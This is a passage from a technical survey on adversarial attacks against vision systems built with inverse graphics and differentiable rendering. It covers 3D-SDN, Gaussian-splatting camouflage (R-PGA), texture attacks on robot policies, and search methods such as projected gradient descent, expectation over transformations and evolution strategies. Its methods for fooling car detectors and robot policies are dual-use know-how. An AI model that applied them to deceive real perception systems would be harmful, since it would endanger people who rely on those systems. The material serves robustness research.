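A single photograph leaves out much of the information about a scene, so a system has to learn from training how to fill it in. In *3D-Aware Scene Manipulation via Inverse Graphics*, Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained a system called 3D-SDN to turn a street image into a list of objects and then back into an image. Both halves of 3D-SDN are differentiable, unlike an earlier de-rendering system that paired a neural network with an ordinary graphics engine. Gradients could not pass back through that engine, and the earlier system handled only simple game scenes such as Minecraft.

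3D-SDN has three branches. The semantic branch labels each pixel as road, sky, tree and so on. The geometric branch finds the cars and vans and estimates their shape and position. The textural branch compresses the appearance of each vehicle, and of each type of background, into a code of five numbers.

The geometric branch starts with a detector that cuts each vehicle out of the image. A network then picks one of eight stock meshes of cars, vans and buses, and reshapes the mesh by moving the points of a 4 × 4 × 4 grid around it. The network also predicts the vehicle's size, distance and rotation, with rotation limited to the vertical axis because vehicles stand on the ground.

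Distance is hard to judge from a cut-out, which no longer shows how large the vehicle was in the image. The network therefore predicts the distance t multiplied by the apparent size:

τ = t · √(wh)

where w and h are the width and height of the vehicle's bounding box in pixels. A car that fills a box 100 pixels square at 10 metres fills one about 50 pixels square at 20 metres, so τ is 1,000 in both cases. The network only has to estimate τ, which depends mainly on the real size of the car, and the program divides it by the size of the box.

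The training images come with correct positions, sizes and rotations but no correct meshes. To train the network to predict shape, Yao and colleagues used Neural 3D Mesh Renderer to draw the predicted mesh's outline and penalised any mismatch with the vehicle's true outline. Training uses the gradient of this penalty to adjust how the network bends the mesh. Choosing among eight meshes is a discrete step with no gradient, so the network learns it by trial and error, with training making a choice more likely if its outline fitted well. An outline doesn't show relief inside it, such as a dent in a door facing the camera.

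A learned renderer then generates the image from the pixel labels, the surface normals, the texture codes and each vehicle's rotation, rounded to one of 24 directions. Yao and colleagues kept the texture codes short because the network tended to also store the vehicle's pose in them. With pose supplied separately, the renderer can turn a car from back to front and remove the tail lights.

Yao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the geometry on Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated street scenes. The average error in distance was about 4%, and the rotation score was equivalent to a constant error of about 13 degrees. Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, has no 3D labels to train on, so the network trained on Virtual KITTI supplied a first guess, and 16 steps of gradient descent then adjusted the position and shape to make the outlines fit better. Loper and Black had suggested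 this two-step approach for OpenDR.

In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) used 3D-SDN to attack the detector SqueezeDet. They first had to replace several image operations in 3D-SDN with differentiable versions. They then de-rendered Virtual KITTI images, changed the scene parameters along the gradient, rendered the images again and passed them to the detector.

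Rendering a scene again introduced artefacts even when nothing in it had changed. Jain and colleagues therefore passed all 6,339 training images through 3D-SDN without altering the scenes, and retrained the detector on the output. On unaltered scenes, the retrained detector scored 99.4 out of 100 for mean average precision, a measure of detection performance. Changing the vehicles' positions, rotations and meshes together reduced the score to 65.9. Because the detector had already adapted to the artefacts, they are unlikely to explain the whole drop. But the result applies to a detector trained on 3D-SDN's images, which people gave low ratings for realism. Jain and colleagues blamed the low ratings on the quality of the rendering.

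Yao and colleagues listed unusual appearances, unusual poses and deformable shapes such as human bodies as problems for future work. The first two matter especially for attacks, because a search for failures tends to move towards unusual scenes, where a learned system has had the least training. 3D-SDN can't represent an overturned van at all, because its vehicles rotate only about the vertical axis. It also has no separate parameter for light, so an attacker can change how the weather looks through the background's texture codes but can't move the sun and have every object's shading change to match.

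### Fitting a scene to many photographs

With dozens of photographs of the same place, a program can measure much of what 3D-SDN has to guess. It first matches points that appear in several photographs and works out where each camera stood. This step, called structure from motion, also produces a sparse cloud of 3D points. The program then adjusts a scene model until its renderings match the photographs, which in the simplest version means minimising

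E(Φ) = Σ_k Σ_p ‖C_kp(Φ) − C*_kp‖²

where C*_kp is the colour of pixel p in photograph k, and C_kp(Φ) is the colour that the model gives for the same pixel from the same camera position. This is Loper and Black's objective summed over many photographs. Implementations differ in how they measure the error.

In a NeRF, Φ consists of the network's weights. Each step of the fit renders a random batch of pixels, compares them with the photographs and corrects the weights. In 3DGS, Φ is a list of ellipsoids. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes each one by a centre, three widths, a rotation, an opacity and a set of spherical harmonic coefficients for colour. Each of the three colour channels usually has 16 coefficients, which brings the total to 59 numbers per ellipsoid. The fit starts with ellipsoids at the points of the sparse cloud. As it proceeds, the program adds ellipsoids where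 detail is missing and deletes those that have become almost transparent.

A 3DGS scene is easier to edit than a NeRF because an attacker can select the ellipsoids that make up a car and leave the rest alone. A NeRF stores the whole scene in shared weights, so a change meant for the car can also alter the road. Lou and colleagues describe an earlier attack that avoided this problem by turning a NeRF into a mesh and optimising the mesh's texture and shape. Printing a pattern made with 3DGS still requires a surface, so Lou and colleagues convert the ellipsoids into a mesh to extract the finished pattern.

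The fit is reliable only where several cameras captured the same surface. To a single camera, an ellipsoid 0.1 metres wide at a distance of 5 metres looks the same as one 0.2 metres wide at 10 metres. Unless a second camera captured it from another angle, the program can put the ellipsoid at either distance without increasing the error. From a new viewpoint, misplaced ellipsoids appear as coloured blobs hanging in the air, known as floaters. An attack that searches over camera positions may find a view in which the victim model fails because of a floater, so the search should stay close to the original viewpoints.

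### Why light and colour are hard to separate

Suppose a matt car door has a brightness of 0.4 in a photograph. If we ignore the camera's exposure, brightness is albedo multiplied by the light that reaches the surface. The door could be pale, with an albedo of 0.8 under a light of 0.5, or darker, with an albedo of 0.5 under a light of 0.8. Photographs from other angles don't help tell these cases apart, because a matt surface looks equally bright from every angle.

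The two explanations give different results once the attacker edits the scene. Covering the door with paint of albedo 0.2 gives a brightness of 0.1 under the first explanation and 0.16 under the second. Raising the light to 1.0 instead gives the original door a brightness of 0.8 under the first and 0.5 under the second. An attacker who picked the wrong explanation would optimise a pattern that is too dark or too bright compared with the rest of the image. Similarly, if the program mistakes a shadow on the door for dark paint, the shadow stays in place when the attacker moves the sun.

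Holding a reference card of known albedo against the door would show how strong the light is. If the card has an albedo of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.45, the light is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so the door, with a brightness of 0.4, has an albedo of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Without a card, a program has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how a highlight on shiny paint moves when the camera moves.

Plain 3DGS avoids the question. It stores the product of light and albedo, 0.4 in this example, and lets that value vary with the viewing direction d:

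c(d) = Σ k_lm · Y_lm(d)

The spherical harmonics Y_lm are the smooth functions that Liu and colleagues used for lighting, and each ellipsoid has its own coefficients k_lm. Because an ellipsoid's color can vary with viewing direction, the model can reproduce highlights and reflections without representing what causes them.

The same freedom to vary colour with viewing angle causes trouble in an attack. Take an ellipsoid with brightness c = 0.5 + 0.4x, where x runs from −1 for a camera on the left to 1 for a camera on the right. Its brightness is 0.1 from the left and 0.9 from the right. While the program is fitting the scene, the photographs limit such variation to what the cameras recorded. The attack removes that limit, so the optimiser can create a different pattern for each view. Ordinary paint can't vary this way, and if the attacker prints the average brightness of 0.5, neither camera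 records the pattern that fooled the victim model.

Lou and colleagues observed this inconsistency between views when they generated camouflage with plain 3DGS, and they report that it kept the search from settling on a single pattern. An attacker could avoid adding new differences between views by freezing the coefficients that vary with direction and changing only the constant one, but the recorded light would remain in the colours. The freedom to vary colour with viewing direction is useful only to someone who attacks the scene file itself, as Hull and colleagues did in *ComplicitSplat*.

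### Rebuilding an object so that its lighting can change

R-PGA replaces each ellipsoid's stored colour with physical properties: an albedo, a roughness, a metallic value and a surface normal. Roughness determines how widely a highlight spreads, and the metallic value determines whether the surface reflects light like paint or like bare metal. An ellipsoid on a surface is usually flat, like a coin, so R-PGA takes its shortest axis as the normal.

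The program computes each ellipsoid's colour by solving the rendering equation with a reflectance function from Disney. Direct light comes from an environment map, a panoramic image of the light arriving from every direction. Spherical harmonics represent the light that has bounced off other surfaces, and a visibility term accounts for blocked directions. The fit still minimises the difference between renderings and photographs. Afterwards, the attack changes only the albedo, which is the same from every viewpoint, and the program can swap in another environment map to show the object in different weather.

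The physical model reduces the ambiguity but does not eliminate it. All parts of the object share one environment map, so the program can't fit a separate light to each patch of colour. But on a completely matt object, doubling all the light and halving every albedo would leave every image unchanged.

Lou and colleagues used a segmentation model to cut the target object out of every photograph, and rebuilt only that object. They had first tried to separate light from material across the entire scene, but the reconstruction collapsed. The outer parts of an outdoor scene appear in few photographs, so the program got their shape wrong. The wrong shape produced wrong surface normals, which led to a wrong split between light and material, and the errors reinforced one another. Separating light from material in those regions would have helped little anyway, because the attack never edits them.

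The program assembles each finished image from three sources:

- The relightable model supplies the area that the attacker can paint, which the researchers mark on the object beforehand, for example with red stickers.
- The original photograph supplies the rest of the object.
- An image-translation model supplies the background. It takes the original photograph, the new environment map and the relit object, and produces a background to match the new light.

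To train the background model, Lou and colleagues collected 21,600 pairs of images from the driving simulator CARLA. Each pair shows the same scene under two weather conditions, and the set covers 18 models of car.

This design has drawbacks. Lou and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying on CARLA because its images differ from the real world, but their own background model was trained on CARLA and may reproduce some of the same differences. The background is also a plausible guess, because the program does not calculate where the car's shadow would fall. According to the paper's formulas, the unpainted parts of the object come from the photograph, so they keep their original lighting even when the paint next to them is relit. Each composite also needs a photograph from the same viewpoint, so the camera can only be placed where someone has taken one.

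The relightable reconstruction and the separate treatment of the background both seem to strengthen the attack. Lou and colleagues tested six detectors and measured their average precision, which is lower when the attack is stronger. They counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. The full method brought the average across the detectors down to 0.068, compared with 0.126 without the relightable reconstruction and 0.107 without the separate treatment of the background. For this test, the researchers rebuilt the car from images from the CARLA simulator, so the figures don't measure how well the method recovers a car from real photographs.

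### When the simulator supplies no gradients

In research on robots, the scene often exists already in a simulator, which knows every shape, material and lamp exactly but usually provides no derivatives. *Tex3D* solves this by combining two renderers. The simulator MuJoCo draws the whole scene, the differentiable renderer nvdiffrast draws only the attacked object, and a mask joins the two images:

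I = M ⊙ I_obj(T) + (1 − M) ⊙ I_sim

Here T is the object's texture, I_obj is the image of the object and I_sim is the simulator's image. The mask M is 1 at pixels where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Only the first term depends on T, so

∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂I · M · ∂I_obj/∂T

The simulator does not appear in the derivative, so it can stay as it is. If a robot's gripper hides part of a bottle, M is 0 at those pixels, so they contribute nothing to the gradient.

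The approach works for texture because repainting an object does not move its outline. If the search changed the object's shape or position, the mask would have to change too, but the mask comes from the simulator and has no derivative, so the gradient would lack the boundary term. The formula also ignores light that reflects from the object onto its surroundings, so a red bowl can't tint the white plate beside it.

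The gradient is useful only if both renderers draw the object in the same way. At every step, *Tex3D* copies the object's pose, the camera and the lighting from MuJoCo to nvdiffrast. It places each corner v of the mesh in the image with three matrices:

v_image = P · C · W · v

W places the object in the world, C expresses that position relative to the camera, and P applies the camera's perspective. For the lighting, *Tex3D* reads three settings from MuJoCo's scene file: the brightness of the ambient light, the brightness of the directed light and the object's reflectance. After each update, the program also applies the new texture to the object in MuJoCo.

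*Tex3D* used OpenVLA, one of the robot policies it attacked, to check how well the combined images matched MuJoCo's. With the object's normal texture, switching from MuJoCo's images to the combined images raised the policy's failure rate by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points on four groups of tasks. Changes this small could be due to chance, since each task had only 50 trials.

Alignment makes the attack much more effective. The full method caused OpenVLA to fail in 88.1% of trials on average. The failure rate fell to 65.8% without matching the pose and camera, and to 76.8% without matching the lighting, presumably because the search was then optimising a texture for images the robot would never see. Rendering the whole scene in nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 84.6% and took about 24.8 seconds per step instead of 7.2.

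Copying the settings may not be enough if two renderers use them differently. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, fitted the light and material to images from the simulator instead. They took frames in which the object had its original texture, drew the object over itself with the renderer PyTorch3D, and adjusted the settings until the two versions matched:

ψ* = argmin over ψ of the average difference between M ⊙ I_obj(T₀; ψ) and M ⊙ I_sim

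T₀ is the original texture. The settings ψ include the position and colour of a light for each camera, the shininess of each object, and how strongly each object reflects ambient, directed and mirror-like light. All tasks share these settings, so the program can't adapt them to a single image.

Because the original texture is known, this fit avoids most of the ambiguity between albedo and light. As with the reference card, knowing the surface colour makes it possible to infer the light from the brightness of the pixels. Each camera has its own fitted light even though both look at the same table, so the lights are corrections that make the images match and may not correspond to actual lamps in the simulator.

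Dai and colleagues then froze the settings before the attack. They were concerned that an attack on a badly matched renderer might optimise against rendering artefacts. Freezing the settings also restricts the search to what the attacker controls. If the light had stayed adjustable, the optimiser could have lowered the loss by changing the lamp instead of the paint.

To measure the effect of the renderer alone, Dai and colleagues ran the robot policies with the original texture drawn by PyTorch3D. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the success rate of a second policy, π0.5, changed by at most 2. With 100 trials per setting, differences of this size can arise by chance. The control shows that redrawing the object does little harm, but it does not rule out that an optimised texture exploits some peculiarity of PyTorch3D, because the final tests also used PyTorch3D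 to draw the object.

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) removed this possibility in a similar attack on a robot with a camera on its wrist. It used the combined images while optimising the texture, but ran all the final tests with the simulator's own renderer.

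## Losses and search over scene parameters

An attacker who has an editable scene still needs a loss and a way to lower it. The loss depends on what the victim model outputs. The best way to lower it depends mainly on how many scene parameters the attacker can change and whether useful gradients are available.

### Losses for different victim models

A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

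p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Liu and colleagues used a loss that covers both targeted and untargeted attacks:

L = log p_y − log p_t

Here y is the correct class and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. If p_y is 0.9 and p_t is 0.01, the loss is log 90 = 4.5. It reaches zero when the two classes are equally likely. An untargeted attack drops the second term.

Log probabilities respond weakly when the classifier is confident. The derivative of log p_y with respect to z_y is 1 − p_y, which is only 0.01 when p_y is 0.99. In two of their attacks, Jain and colleagues avoided this by working with the raw score z_y. But lowering z_y changes the label only if it drops below another class's score, and the other scores may be falling too. Their third attack, adapted from a pixel attack by Carlini and Wagner, compares the scores. In its untargeted form, it minimises

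‖Δ‖ + c · max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, 0)

where Δ is the change in the scene parameters and c sets the balance between the two terms. Once another class has the highest score, the second term is zero and the search only tries to make the change smaller.

A detector outputs many boxes, each with a confidence score. In their camouflage attack R-PGA, Lou and colleagues lower the confidence of the box that best overlaps the true one:

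L = conf(b_m*), where m* = argmax over m of IoU(b_true, b_m)

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes that are 2 units apart horizontally share 80 of 120 square units, so their IoU is 0.67. This loss counts only the box with the highest IoU, so it ignores a box at 0.7 if another is at 0.8, although either would normally count as a correct detection. Paint that suppresses one will probably suppress the other, though, since both cover nearly the same pixels. The loss used to train the detector SqueezeDet has separate terms for box position, confidence and class, and Jain and colleagues attacked only the confidence term.

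A depth network estimates the distance D_p to the surface at each pixel p. To make a car seem farther away, an attacker can minimise

L = −(1/|M|) Σ_{p∈M} D_p

where M is the set of pixels that show the car. Reversing the sign makes the car seem nearer. The one depth attack listed in *RenderBender*, 3D²Fool, optimises a pattern that is not tied to a particular object.

A robot policy turns an image I and an instruction g into a movement a(I, g). An attacker can minimise ‖a(I, g) − a*‖² to cause a particular movement a*, or −‖a(I, g) − a₀‖² to cause any error, where a₀ is the policy's movement in the unaltered scene. Some policies, including OpenVLA, output movements as a series of discrete tokens, so the attacker can apply a classification loss to each token. All of these losses depend on a single image, but the robot takes a new image after each movement and may correct an earlier error,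 so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the task will fail.

### Projected gradient descent

The basic search takes a step against the gradient and then returns the parameters to the allowed range:

Φ ← Π(Φ − γ · ∂L/∂Φ)

The projection Π replaces the parameters with the nearest allowed values. The allowed range is often a parametric norm-ball, a limit ε on how far the parameters may move from their starting values Φ₀:

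‖Φ − Φ₀‖ ≤ ε

The projection can also enforce other rules, such as keeping a car on the road.

Suppose a lamp shines on a matt patch at an angle θ from the surface normal, so the patch has brightness 0.8 cos θ. The victim model computes the score 10(brightness − 0.5) and outputs "car" if the score is positive. The attacker can move only the lamp and uses the score as the loss. The chain rule gives

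∂L/∂θ = 10 · (−0.8 sin θ) = −8 sin θ

At 30 degrees, the brightness is 0.693, the score is 1.93 and the gradient is −4 per radian. With a step size of 0.05, the angle grows by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 radians, to 41.5 degrees, and the score falls to 1.00. The gradient is now −5.30, so the next step adds 0.265 radians and brings the angle to 56.6 degrees. The brightness is then 0.440 and the score is −0.60, so the model no longer outputs "car" and the attack has succeeded in two steps.

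Now suppose the lamp may move only 20 degrees from its starting position. The first step is the same. The second would again reach 56.6 degrees, but the projection returns the lamp to 50 degrees, where the score is 0.14. Further steps end at the same place, so the attack fails. The score reaches zero at 51.3 degrees, so no search could succeed within this limit. In a real scene, the attacker doesn't know where the threshold lies, and so can't tell from a failed search whether the allowed range contains no adversarial scene or the search missed it.

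Real scenes also mix parameters with different units. A change of 0.2 might be a modest rotation in radians but a severe distortion if it moves one corner of a small mesh. Jain and colleagues gave each type of parameter its own step size and limit. In their projected gradient attack on the classifier VGG-16, pose had a step size of 0.20 and a limit of 1.0, while mesh corners had a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05. They chose such settings after three people independently inspected the renderings. Another of their attacks uses only the sign of the gradient, as the fast gradient sign method does for pixels. The update formulas in the paper add the gradient of z_y instead of subtracting it. This would make the classifier more confident in the correct answer, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

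### Averaging over configurations

To make paint work from many angles and in different weather, attackers use expectation over transformations (EoT), the method behind Athalye and colleagues' 3D-printed turtle. It minimises the average loss over the configurations c in which a camera might record the object:

minimise over T: E_c[L(f(r(T, c)))]

T is the texture, or whatever else the attacker controls. In R-PGA, a configuration consists of the camera's pitch, compass direction and distance, and an environment map. At each step, the program samples some configurations, renders the object in each and averages the gradients. Averaging favors changes that help in most views, because a change that helps in one view and hurts equally in another cancels out. With batches of eight over 20,000 steps, the program renders 160,000 images.

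The same method works for light and shape, and the target label can differ between views. Liu and colleagues found a single lighting condition that fooled a classifier from several angles. They also reshaped a model of a jaguar so that the classifier labelled it a cat from one viewpoint and a dog from another.

EoT has to change form when the camera position is what the attacker is looking for. Nobody can place a real camera exactly, so a single bad viewpoint is of little use. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for a whole region of bad viewpoints around objects they had captured as NeRFs. They described the region by a probability distribution p(v) over six camera parameters, three for rotation and three for position, and maximised

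E_{v∼p}[L(f(r(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

Here L is the ordinary classification loss, which rises as the classifier fails, and H is the entropy, which is larger for a more spread-out distribution. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to the single viewpoint with the highest loss. A wide region of viewpoints also guards against flaws in the NeRF, because a rendering error is unlikely to fool the classifier from many different positions unless the search has optimised for that.

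To keep the camera within bounds without projection, Dong and colleagues sampled u from a normal distribution and set the camera parameters to v = a · tanh(u) + b, which always lies between b − a and b + a. A single normal distribution tends to cover one cluster of viewpoints, and *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for failing to find diverse viewpoints. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues used a mixture of normal distributions instead.

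An attack can have a low average score and still fail in some configurations. In a variant of the lamp and patch example, the attacker chooses the albedo ρ, and the lamp's angle θ is 0 degrees half the time and 60 degrees the other half. The score is still 10(ρ cos θ − 0.5). With ρ = 0.6, the scores are 1 and −2, so the average is −0.5. Although the average is negative, the model still outputs "car" whenever the lamp is at 0 degrees. To fool it at both angles, the attacker needs an albedo below 0.5.

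### Concentrating on hard configurations

An attacker who wants the texture to work everywhere can minimise the highest loss instead of the average:

minimise over T: max over c of L(f(r(T, c)))

Solving this directly requires searching for the hardest configuration before every change to the texture, which Lou and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. They also noticed that three earlier camouflage methods failed at similar camera angles. This suggested that the car's shape and unpainted parts make some views hard whatever the pattern, so it would be useful for the program to store those views.

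Their method, hard physical configuration mining, divides the configurations into bins and stores a difficulty score s_i for each. When the program uses bin i and obtains the loss L, it updates the score:

s_i ← μ · s_i + (1 − μ) · L

With μ = 0.5, the new score is halfway between the old score and the latest loss. The program then chooses bins with probability

P_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

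The temperature τ controls how strongly the search favours difficult bins, and Lou and colleagues set it to 1. All scores start at a high value, such as 10. If the first loss in a bin is 0.2, its score drops to 5.1, and each unused bin is then about 134 times as likely to be chosen next as that one. The search therefore begins with a nearly systematic sweep of the bins. If the loss stays at 0.2, the score reaches 0.28 after seven visits.

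Lou and colleagues claim that this procedure is mathematically equivalent to minimising a smooth stand-in for the maximum, the log-sum-exp:

J = τ · log Σ_i exp(L_i/τ)

The gradient of J is a weighted average of the gradients of the losses L_i, with weights proportional to exp(L_i/τ). Choosing bins with these weights as probabilities would give the same gradient on average. But the algorithm computes its probabilities from the table scores s_i, which match the proof's only if the table holds current losses. Each score is partly an old value, and it stays fixed while the program works on other bins, even though every texture update changes the losses in all bins. Suppose τ = 1 and two bins have current losses of 0.9 and 0.1 but table scores of 0.2 and 0.6. The program would choose the first bin 69% of the time using the current losses, but chooses it only 40% of the time using the table scores.

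The temperature matters even more. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so with τ = 1 and an up-to-date table of single-image losses, the weights differ by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. The program would visit a view in which the detector is certain of the car less than three times as often as one in which the car has vanished. The paper's guarantee for M bins is

max L_i ≤ J ≤ max L_i + τ · log M

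With 100 bins and τ = 1, the upper limit is 4.6 above the worst loss, although the losses can differ by no more than 1. Minimising J can therefore select a texture with a higher worst loss. Suppose one texture gives a loss of 1 in one bin and 0 in the other 99, while another gives 0.1 in every bin. J is 4.62 for the first and 4.71 for the second, so the search selects the first, even though it fails completely in one view. With τ = 0.1, the values are 1.00 and 0.56, and the search selects the second.

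Even so, the method improved the attack. Removing it raised the detectors' average precision from 0.068 to 0.097. These figures are averages over configurations, so they don't measure how much the worst view improved. Lou and colleagues also plotted the loss across camera angles and found it flatter for R-PGA than for earlier attacks, but those attacks also used different renderers. Given the temperature, some of the benefit may come from the initial sweep and the even coverage of configurations rather than a strong focus on the hardest ones.

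### Gradients compared with sampling

A much simpler search renders many scenes at random and keeps those the classifier handles worst. Jain and colleagues compared this approach with gradient attacks on two classifiers, using the ray tracer redner and 3,670 test images of objects from 12 classes. The gradient attacks took five steps. The sampling methods tried five poses per object and, among those that fooled the classifier, kept the one with the most confident wrong answer. Some runs used a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads evenly over the range, whereas random points can bunch together. Rotation was limited to ±0.75 radians (43 degrees) in the wide range and ±0.3 radians (17 degrees) in the narrow one.

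| Search | Parameters changed | VGG-16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean renderings) | None | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Gradient, Carlini–Wagner loss | Pose and mesh corners | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Gradient, sign only | Pose and mesh corners | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Projected gradient | Pose and mesh corners | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Random, wide | Pose | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Random, narrow | Pose | 83.0% | 74.9% |
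| Halton, wide | Pose | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Halton, narrow | Pose | 75.7% | 79.3% |

Wide Halton sampling reduced the accuracy of both classifiers the most. Its lead is clear in the paper's results for ResNet-50, although the main text describes the sign-only attack as the most damaging to that model. On VGG-16, accuracy was 48.5% under the best gradient attack and 58.2% under wide random sampling, but the gradient attack could also move the mesh's vertices. When it could change only the pose, accuracy was 54.3%, and the sign-only attack, at 61.5%, was slightly less effective than random sampling.

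The ranges of rotation differed too. If the pose settings are in radians, as the sampling ranges are, the sign-only attack on VGG-16 could turn an object by at most 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 radians, the same limit as wide sampling, and the projected gradient attack could turn it by up to 1.0. For ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues tripled the step sizes, so the sign-only attack could reach 2.25 radians, yet Halton sampling within 0.75 radians still did more damage. Narrow sampling covered a much smaller range of rotation than any of the gradient attacks could reach, so its weak results are not evidence that gradients work better.

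Jain and colleagues could probably have sampled dozens of poses in the time one of their gradient attacks took. Each attack took five steps, and redner takes 10 to 20 times as long to compute derivatives as to render an image. They nevertheless called sampling inefficient because it needed five trials for each useful image.

It is less clear why Halton sampling did so much better than random sampling over the same range. Covering the range evenly helps when there are only five samples, but a gap of 31 percentage points on VGG-16 is surprisingly large. The paper also describes the random samples as coming from a Halton sequence, apparently by mistake, so the exact difference between the two procedures is uncertain.

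Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, compared search methods on a harder problem. They wanted the classifier Inception-v3 to give a particular wrong label to each of 30 vehicles and street objects, and they could change only the object's position and rotation. The targets were the 50 wrong labels that an earlier random search had produced most often for each object. All three methods started from the best pose found by random search and ran for 100 iterations:

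- Random search reached the target label in 78% of trials.
- Gradient descent with finite differences, the nudging method that Zeng and colleagues used with Blender, reached it in 92%.
- Gradient descent with derivatives from Neural 3D Mesh Renderer reached it in 32%.

These figures are medians over object-target pairs. Alcorn and colleagues warned that the last figure is not directly comparable with the others. They found the differentiable renderer's gradients surprisingly noisy and its images worse than those of the ordinary renderer used for the other two methods. The result is evidence against the differentiable renderer's approximate derivatives, not against gradients in general, because the most successful method also followed a gradient.

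However, finite differences used more images than random search. Alcorn and colleagues represented each of the three rotation angles by its sine and cosine, which gives nine parameters when added to the three position coordinates. Changing each parameter slightly in both directions takes 18 renderings per step, or 1,800 over 100 steps, whereas random search renders one new pose per iteration. With an equal number of images, random search might have closed some of the gap.

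### Search without the renderer's gradients

NeRF rendering is differentiable, but Dong and colleagues calculated that differentiating a single 400-by-400 image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. They used natural evolution strategies instead, which estimate a gradient from the losses of random samples. To find how the average loss changes with the centre μ of a normal distribution of width σ, the program uses

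∂/∂μ E[L(u)] = E[L(u) · (u − μ)/σ²]

Each sample's loss multiplies its offset from the centre, so the sum points from low-loss samples towards high-loss ones. In the lamp example, suppose the centre is 30 degrees and the program samples 20 and 40 degrees. The scores are 2.52 and 1.13, and with σ = 10 the formula gives

½ · (2.52 × (−10) + 1.13 × 10) / 100 = −0.0695 per degree

or about −3.98 per radian. The exact gradient is −4. ViewFool uses 50 samples per step for 100 steps, which makes 5,000 renderings per object. In exchange, it needs no derivatives from either the renderer or the classifier.

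When both position and rotation could change, ViewFool's viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 in 89% of cases, compared with 54% for random search. These figures cover many views from each method and don't show how ViewFool compares with the worst of 5,000 random views, which would matter to someone looking for a single bad viewpoint.

### When each method works best

Sampling can cover much of the space when there are only a few parameters. It also succeeds quickly when failures are common, as in Alcorn and colleagues' experiments, where the classifier mislabelled the great majority of random poses. But a texture with 1,024 by 1,024 points and three colour channels has about 3.1 million parameters, so finite differences would need 6.3 million renderings for a single step. Random changes are hardly better, because in n dimensions a random step typically makes about 1/√n as much progress as a gradient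 step of the same length, or about 1/1,800 here. A differentiable renderer gives all 3.1 million derivatives in one backward pass, which is why long searches for camouflage depend on one.

Gradients are less useful when the loss is rugged. Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 recognised objects only in small, scattered regions of the pose space, so a local search can easily stop at a poor solution. A local search can also get stuck on a smooth loss. If the lamp in the example starts at 0 degrees, the gradient −8 sin θ is zero and the lamp never moves, although turning it by 52 degrees would fool the model. Finite differences also give zero there, because the score is the same on both sides. Trying a few random angles would find the failure. It helps to sample randomly first and then run gradient descent from there, as Alcorn and colleagues did. Averaging the loss over a wide distribution,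 as ViewFool does, also smooths out small bumps.

The search also depends on the attacker's access to the victim model. An attacker who can see only the model's scores can't compute ∂L/∂I, but finite differences and evolution strategies still work if the number of parameters is small. If the model returns only a label, a small change to the parameters usually leaves the label the same and the estimated gradient is zero, so the attacker has to sample more widely. For a texture with millions of parameters, it is more practical to compute gradients on another model and rely on transfer. Lou and colleagues, for example, optimised their camouflage against the detector YOLOv3 and tested it on five others.

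## Constraints that keep the scene realistic

A search that only lowers the loss may end in a scene with negative light, a car sunk into the road, or paint that reflects more light than falls on it. Attacks therefore add constraints, and papers usually call the result realistic. The word can mean four different things:

- A scene is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature.
- It is possible to manufacture if someone could print, paint or build its altered parts.
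- It is likely to occur if similar scenes turn up often where the victim model works.
- It is unremarkable if a person who saw it would notice nothing odd.

A van lying on its roof is physically possible but rare, and everyone notices it. A car covered in pink and green squares is easy to make and just as noticeable. A shadow that falls in a slightly wrong direction is physically impossible, but few people would notice it.

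Confusion between these meanings has caused disagreement. Liu and colleagues called their lighting and shape attacks realistic because the images still looked natural when some pixel values had changed by about 0.82 on a scale of 0 to 1. A pixel attack of the same size ruined the image. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2019) objected that such lighting changes were visible, and that changing the light is less realistic in open environments. This objection was about what an attacker can do and what people would notice, while Liu and colleagues meant that the image looked natural.

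### Limits on distance from the starting scene

A parametric norm-ball requires a measure of how far a scene has changed from its starting point, but scene parameters have no common unit. If a search turns a car by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and moves it by 0.1 metres, the Euclidean distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. With the position in centimetres, the distance for the same change is √(0.1² + 10²) = 10.0, nearly all of it from the movement. With the rotation in degrees and the position in metres, it is 5.7, nearly all of it from the rotation. Colour adds a third scale. Weights can put the parameters on one scale, but someone has to choose how many metres of movement count the same as one radian of rotation.

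Jain and colleagues wrote in a footnote that a suitable norm should measure the change in the scene and also approximate human perception, and that it is unclear whether one function can do both. For weather or a background, it is not even obvious what it means to add a small change to the parameters.

Liu and colleagues let each lighting coefficient change by at most 0.1 and each surface point move by at most 0.002 along each axis. The effect of these limits depends on the scene. An increase of 0.1 raises a lighting coefficient of 1 by a tenth but doubles a coefficient of 0.1. If a mesh 1 unit long represents a 4.5-metre car, 0.002 units is 9 millimetres. Raising one corner of a triangle 0.01 units high by that small distance still tilts the triangle by about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, which can change its shading noticeably.

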